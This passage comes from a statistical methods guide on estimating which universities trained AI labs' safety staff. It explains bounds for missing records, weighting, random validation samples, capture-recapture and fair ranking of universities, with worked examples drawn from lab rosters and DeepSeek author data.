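For the roster, the lower bound is 32 ÷ 152 = 21% and the upper bound is (32 + 24) ÷ 152 = 37%. Including the 47 unseen staff raises the number of people with unknown training from 24 to 71 and widens the bounds to 16% and 52%.

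| Population | People | Training unknown | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with known training | 128 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Roster | 152 | 24 | 21% | 37% |
| All staff, odds ratio 1 | 199 | 71 | 16% | 52% |
| All staff, odds ratio 2 | 246 | 118 | 13% | 61% |
| All staff, odds ratio 3 | 293 | 165 | 11% | 67% |

The gap between the bounds equals the share of people whose training is unknown. Adding more people narrows the gap only if their training is easier to establish.

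The roster's bounds do not rely on capture-recapture, so they are much safer than the bounds for all staff. They assume that the 152 people belong on the roster and that the 128 education records are correct. A study should report the roster's bounds even if it cannot justify an estimate of the total. The bounds for all staff also depend on the estimated total of 199, which could be wrong through chance as well as bias. If the total were 226, the top of the range for chance error, the bounds for all staff would be 14% and 58%.

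If a pollster has to give one number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds, because it minimises the largest possible error. This makes some sense in a race with two candidates, but not for universities. The midpoint for A would be 34%, which assumes that half of the 71 people trained at A. Doing the same for every university would count the same people many times, so the shares would add up to far more than 100%.

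### Bounds for the DeepSeek figure

The same calculation is useful for other published figures. The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update on DeepSeek's authors found that 145 of the 271 people with known affiliations (53.5%) had been only at Chinese institutions. The full list has 356 authors, so 85 have no known affiliation. The share for all 356 is therefore between 145 ÷ 356 = 41% and (145 + 85) ÷ 356 = 65%.

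The update's claim that over half of DeepSeek's researchers have never had an affiliation outside China therefore depends on the 85. The claim holds for the full group of 356 if at least 34 of the 85 (40%) have never had an affiliation outside China. That seems likely, because the people without records in the 2025 study were mostly junior, and junior people have had less time to work abroad. If the 85 are at least as likely as the others to have stayed in China, the share is between 53.5% and 65%.

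Missing records are a bigger problem for the comparison with the previous year. In the 2025 study by Zegart and Johnston, the figure was 111 of 201 (55.2%). The bounds for all 223 authors in that study are 50% and 60%, both within the 2026 bounds. The update describes a slight fall, but the share could have risen or fallen. It also reports that 80 people had an American affiliation at some time. That is 30% of those with known affiliations, but the share of all authors could be anywhere from 22% to 46%.

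These bounds account only for missing records, not incorrect ones. Merged OpenAlex profiles probably list foreign affiliations that some of these authors never had.

Bounds can also show that a figure is almost uninformative. Mortensen's ranking of OpenAI's employees lists 192 Stanford graduates. If the ranking covers only the roughly 1,480 of about 3,500 employees whose profiles name a university, Stanford's share of the whole company could be anywhere from 5% to 63%. The upper bound is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the roughly 2,020 employees without a listed university, and the ranking does not state one.

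### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

Bounds as wide as 16% to 52% are of little use to a funder choosing between universities. An estimator can narrow them by making an assumption about the 71 people whose training is unknown:

| Assumption about the 71 people | Number from A | A's share of all 199 staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 71 | 16% to 52% |
| Between 10% and 40% trained at A | 7 to 28 | 20% to 30% |
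| A's share is within 10 points of the known 25% | 11 to 25 | 21% to 29% |
| A's share is no higher than the known 25% | 0 to 18 | 16% to 25% |
| A's share is exactly the known 25% | 18 | 25% |

The last row gives the simple share, 25%. A study that reports only this figure for the whole staff therefore relies on the strongest assumption in the table, usually without stating it.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the temptation to make such assumptions "the lure of incredible certitude". He argues that researchers are tempted to assume more than they can defend because the scientific community rewards strong findings and the public rewards simple, definite answers. Many scientists still prefer a single estimate to a range. That preference is reasonable when the bounds are as wide as 49 points either side, since readers would learn nothing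 from such a poll. Pollsters can compare past polls with election results to see which assumptions worked, but nobody has a full list of a lab's safety staff to compare with a roster, so assumptions about the missing people need other evidence.

**People who were hard to find.** The unknowns on the roster probably resemble the people whose education took hours to find more than those whose CV came up at once. Suppose the estimator found 100 people quickly, 28 of them from A (28%), and another 28 only after a long search, 4 of them from A (14%). A's share of all 128 is 25%, and it is reasonable to assume that its share of the 24 unknowns is lower. The results of the long search are weaker evidence about the 47 people on neither list, who are missing for a different reason.

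**University A's own graduates.** The estimator can look for the 24 unknowns in a complete list of A's graduates. Suppose this search finds two, rules out 18 and leaves four whose names are too common to settle. A's share of the roster is then between 34 and 38 of 152, or 22% to 25%. The estimator does not need to know where the other 18 trained. But the result depends on the list being complete and accurate, and the estimator needs to run the same search for other universities before comparing them with A.

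If most of the 24 people whose training is unknown are safeguards engineers, A's share of the safeguards engineers with known training is a better guide to how many of them trained at A than its share of the whole roster. That share can still be misleading if graduates of A keep fuller profiles than their colleagues do.

Manski also warns against choosing assumptions to reach a conclusion decided in advance. The simplest protection is to write down the assumption and the reason for it before calculating A's share. Showing the bounds without the assumption lets readers who reject it see the range of shares that is still possible.

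### Weighting people by their chance of being seen

Reweighting gives more weight to people whose kind the records tend to miss. Each person's weight is one divided by the estimated chance that someone like them would be on the roster with known training. A person with a one-in-three chance counts as three people, themselves and two others the study missed.

In the version of the lab with well-known and other staff, Chapman's formula gave estimates of about 50 and 239 people for the two groups. If the study has training information for 48 well-known people, 20 of them from A, and for 80 others, 12 of them from A, the total from A is the same 32 of 128 as before.

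| | Estimated staff | Training known | Chance of being seen | Weight | Known A graduates | Weighted A graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 50 | 48 | 96% | 1.04 | 20 | 21 |
| Others | 239 | 80 | 33% | 2.99 | 12 | 36 |
| Total | 289 | 128 | | | 32 | 57 |

A's weighted share is 57 of 289, or about 20%, five percentage points below the simple share. The simple share was too high because A trained more of the well-known people, who were nearly three times as likely to be found as others.

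The method is simple enough to do by hand. In an exercise in *Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project*, students match two people whose ages are missing with others of the same sex and year of study, then calculate the weights. The exercise cannot show whether the matched people really are alike. *Analyzing Left-Truncated Samples with the Cox Model*, a paper on medical statistics, explains that weighting corrects the bias only if the model of who is missing is right.

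The model behind the weights above could easily be wrong for a lab roster. It assumes that, among the less well-known staff, graduates of A are as likely to be seen as everyone else. If they are more likely to publish, 20% is still too high. As Dominitz and Manski point out, weighting cannot narrow the bounds unless the researcher knows something about the people who are missing.

Weights can also depend on very few people. The estimate of 239 comes from only 12 matches between the two lists, and three more matches would reduce it to 194. No weight can correct for a group that is absent from the data, because there is nobody in it to weight. If a lab's policy staff never appear on any list, the study should state that its share excludes them.

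### Checking a random sample

A validation sample replaces some of these assumptions with evidence. The analyst picks people at random and either researches them far more thoroughly than the rest or asks them where they trained.

The estimator could use a random number generator to pick 12 of the 24 unknowns on the roster. Suppose a thorough search finds where ten of them were trained, and one of the ten came from A. A's bounds for the roster are then 33 ÷ 152 = 22% and (33 + 14) ÷ 152 = 31%, with no assumption about the 14 people who are still unknown. Since only one of the ten came from A, the true share is probably in the lower part of that range.

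The sample has to be random because an assistant who can choose will start with the people who look easiest to find. Combining messages with research is also better than relying on replies alone, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. If only 4 of the 12 reply, where the other 8 trained is still unknown.

Staff who are on neither list are harder to check, because there is no list to sample from. Doerfler and colleagues describe a design that would help. To count the cases of a disease in a population of known size, they combine an unrepresentative list of cases with a random sample of the whole population. Drawing the sample without looking at the list makes the two independent, so capture-recapture is valid no matter how biased the list is. In their example, the population was breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area, the list came from reports of recurrences, and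 study staff checked the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients.

For a lab, the population could be everyone whose public profile names it as their employer. Suppose there are 3,000 such people, including all 152 on the roster. The estimator picks 300 at random and finds out what each one does. Fifteen are already on the roster, and 6 of the other 285 turn out to be safety staff who are missing from it. The population includes 2,848 people who are not on the roster, so the estimated number of missing safety staff is 2,848 × 6 ÷ 285, or about 60, which brings the estimated total to 212.

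Even after 300 searches, the estimate of 60 missing people has a 95% range of about 15 to 105, because safety staff are a small part of the company. Leaving out people in sales, finance and other clearly unrelated jobs would make the search much more efficient. The method also misses anyone without a public profile, and those people may be the hardest to find in every other source too. It is still the best available check on the total. The six new people are also a random sample of the staff the roster missed, so if none of them trained at A, the simple share is probably too high.

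Samples that are not random can give very different pictures of the same field. *How to become an AI safety researcher* describes interviews with eleven people in AI safety and cautions that they were not a random sample. Three had left a doctorate, and almost all the others had finished one or were still working on it. A reader then looked up research staff at three AI safety nonprofits, mostly using websites and LinkedIn, and found that the share who had ever started a doctorate was 1 in 8 at Redwood Research, 5 of 11 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and half at the Alignment Research Center.

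The way people entered each sample explains much of the gap. At least six of the eleven interviewees were doctoral students at the time, so the interviews drew heavily on universities. The reader acknowledged choosing organisations that may have had unusually few people with doctorates, and the Redwood figure left out recent hires. Both sets of numbers are out of date, and neither is a sample of lab staff. Someone estimating how many lab safety researchers have doctorates might assume nearly all based on the interviews, but only an eighth based on Redwood.

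*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, shows how availability affects a sample. The interviewer looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but also for senior people who were easy to track down. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the sample left out a historically influential organisation. Replacing people who don't answer with others who do would create the same fault in a validation sample of lab staff.

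### Comparing and ranking universities

A large university may lead a ranking simply because it awards more doctorates. To adjust for size, an estimator can divide each university's number of lab safety researchers by the number of doctorates it awarded in relevant fields. If University A awarded 600 of these doctorates over ten years and 30 of those graduates are on the roster, its rate is 5%. A smaller university with 12 people from 150 doctorates has a rate of 8%. These rates miss graduates who work in lab safety but are absent from the roster, unlike rates from forward tracing, which starts from a full list of graduates.

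The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) publishes suitable counts. According to its *Top 20 doctorate-granting institutions ranked by total number of research doctorate recipients*, American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, and 20 of those universities awarded 948 of them, or 37%. If a study found that the same 20 had trained 60% of a lab's researchers with American computing doctorates, they would be overrepresented by a factor of 1.6, which is a weaker preference for a narrow elite than the 60% alone might suggest.

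The numerator and denominator have to cover the same population. The NCSES figures include only research doctorates from accredited American institutions, so a study should leave graduates of Toronto or Oxford out of this comparison. It should also either leave out physics and statistics doctorates or add those fields to the denominator.

The doctorate count should also cover all the years in which the lab staff graduated. Dividing by the latest year's doctorates alone would make fast-growing departments look less successful than they are. The Computing Research Association (CRA) found that doctorates in computer science rose by 16.1% in 2025 and by 50.6% over five years, among the departments it followed throughout.

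Rankings become unreliable when most universities have only one or two people. Of the 65 American institutions in Zegart and Johnston's table of DeepSeek authors' affiliations, 59 have one author and five have two. The University of Southern California is first with three. One of the three is a "B. Zhang", a name that OpenAlex can easily merge with others. If that record is wrong, Southern California ties for first with five others, including Auburn and North Texas.

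Small counts make the shares uncertain even when every record is correct. If a university trained 3 people on a team of 40, its Wilson interval is 3% to 20%. For a university that trained one, it is 0.4% to 13%. These intervals overlap so much that ranking one university above the other means very little. Grouping universities into bands, such as those with ten or more people and those with three to nine, reflects this uncertainty better than ranking them individually.

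Unknowns can also reverse a ranking. In the 152-person example, suppose university B trained 22 people, ten fewer than A. B would overtake A if it had trained at least 11 of the 24 unknowns and A had trained none. A's lead on the roster would be certain only if there were fewer than ten unknowns. The bounds for A (21% to 37%) and B (14% to 30%) overlap, but this exaggerates the doubt about the ranking, because the same unknown person cannot have trained at both universities. Comparing the lead with the number of unknowns is simpler and more accurate.

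### What a published estimate should report

A reader cannot check a percentage without the numbers behind it. Any published estimate of where a lab's safety researchers trained should include:

- **Definitions:** which labs and kinds of safety work count, which degree decides the origin, and the date to which the roster applies.
- **Sources:** how many names came from each list, how many were on more than one, when the estimator copied each list, and whether one list led to another.
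- **Counts:** the number of people on the roster, from each university, without a doctorate, with unknown training and not yet searched. People who asked to be removed need a separate count.
- **The simple share:** the numerator and denominator as well as the percentage, with a statement that any confidence interval covers chance error only.
- **Bounds for the roster:** the lowest and highest shares if all the unknowns fell one way or the other.
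- **The estimated total, if any:** the formula, the reason for believing the lists are independent, and the result if they are not.
- **Assumptions:** each one used to narrow the bounds or calculate weights, the evidence for it, and the result without it.
- **Validation:** how the estimator chose the people to check, how many were in the sample, how many remained unknown, and how many errors the check found.
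- **Other reasonable choices:** the share under a narrower and a broader definition of safety, and for each lab separately.

A study may have to combine small universities or withhold names to protect privacy, but it can nearly always publish the total number of unknowns. If an article gives only a percentage, the number of unknowns and the size of the roster are the first things to ask for, because they are enough to calculate the bounds.
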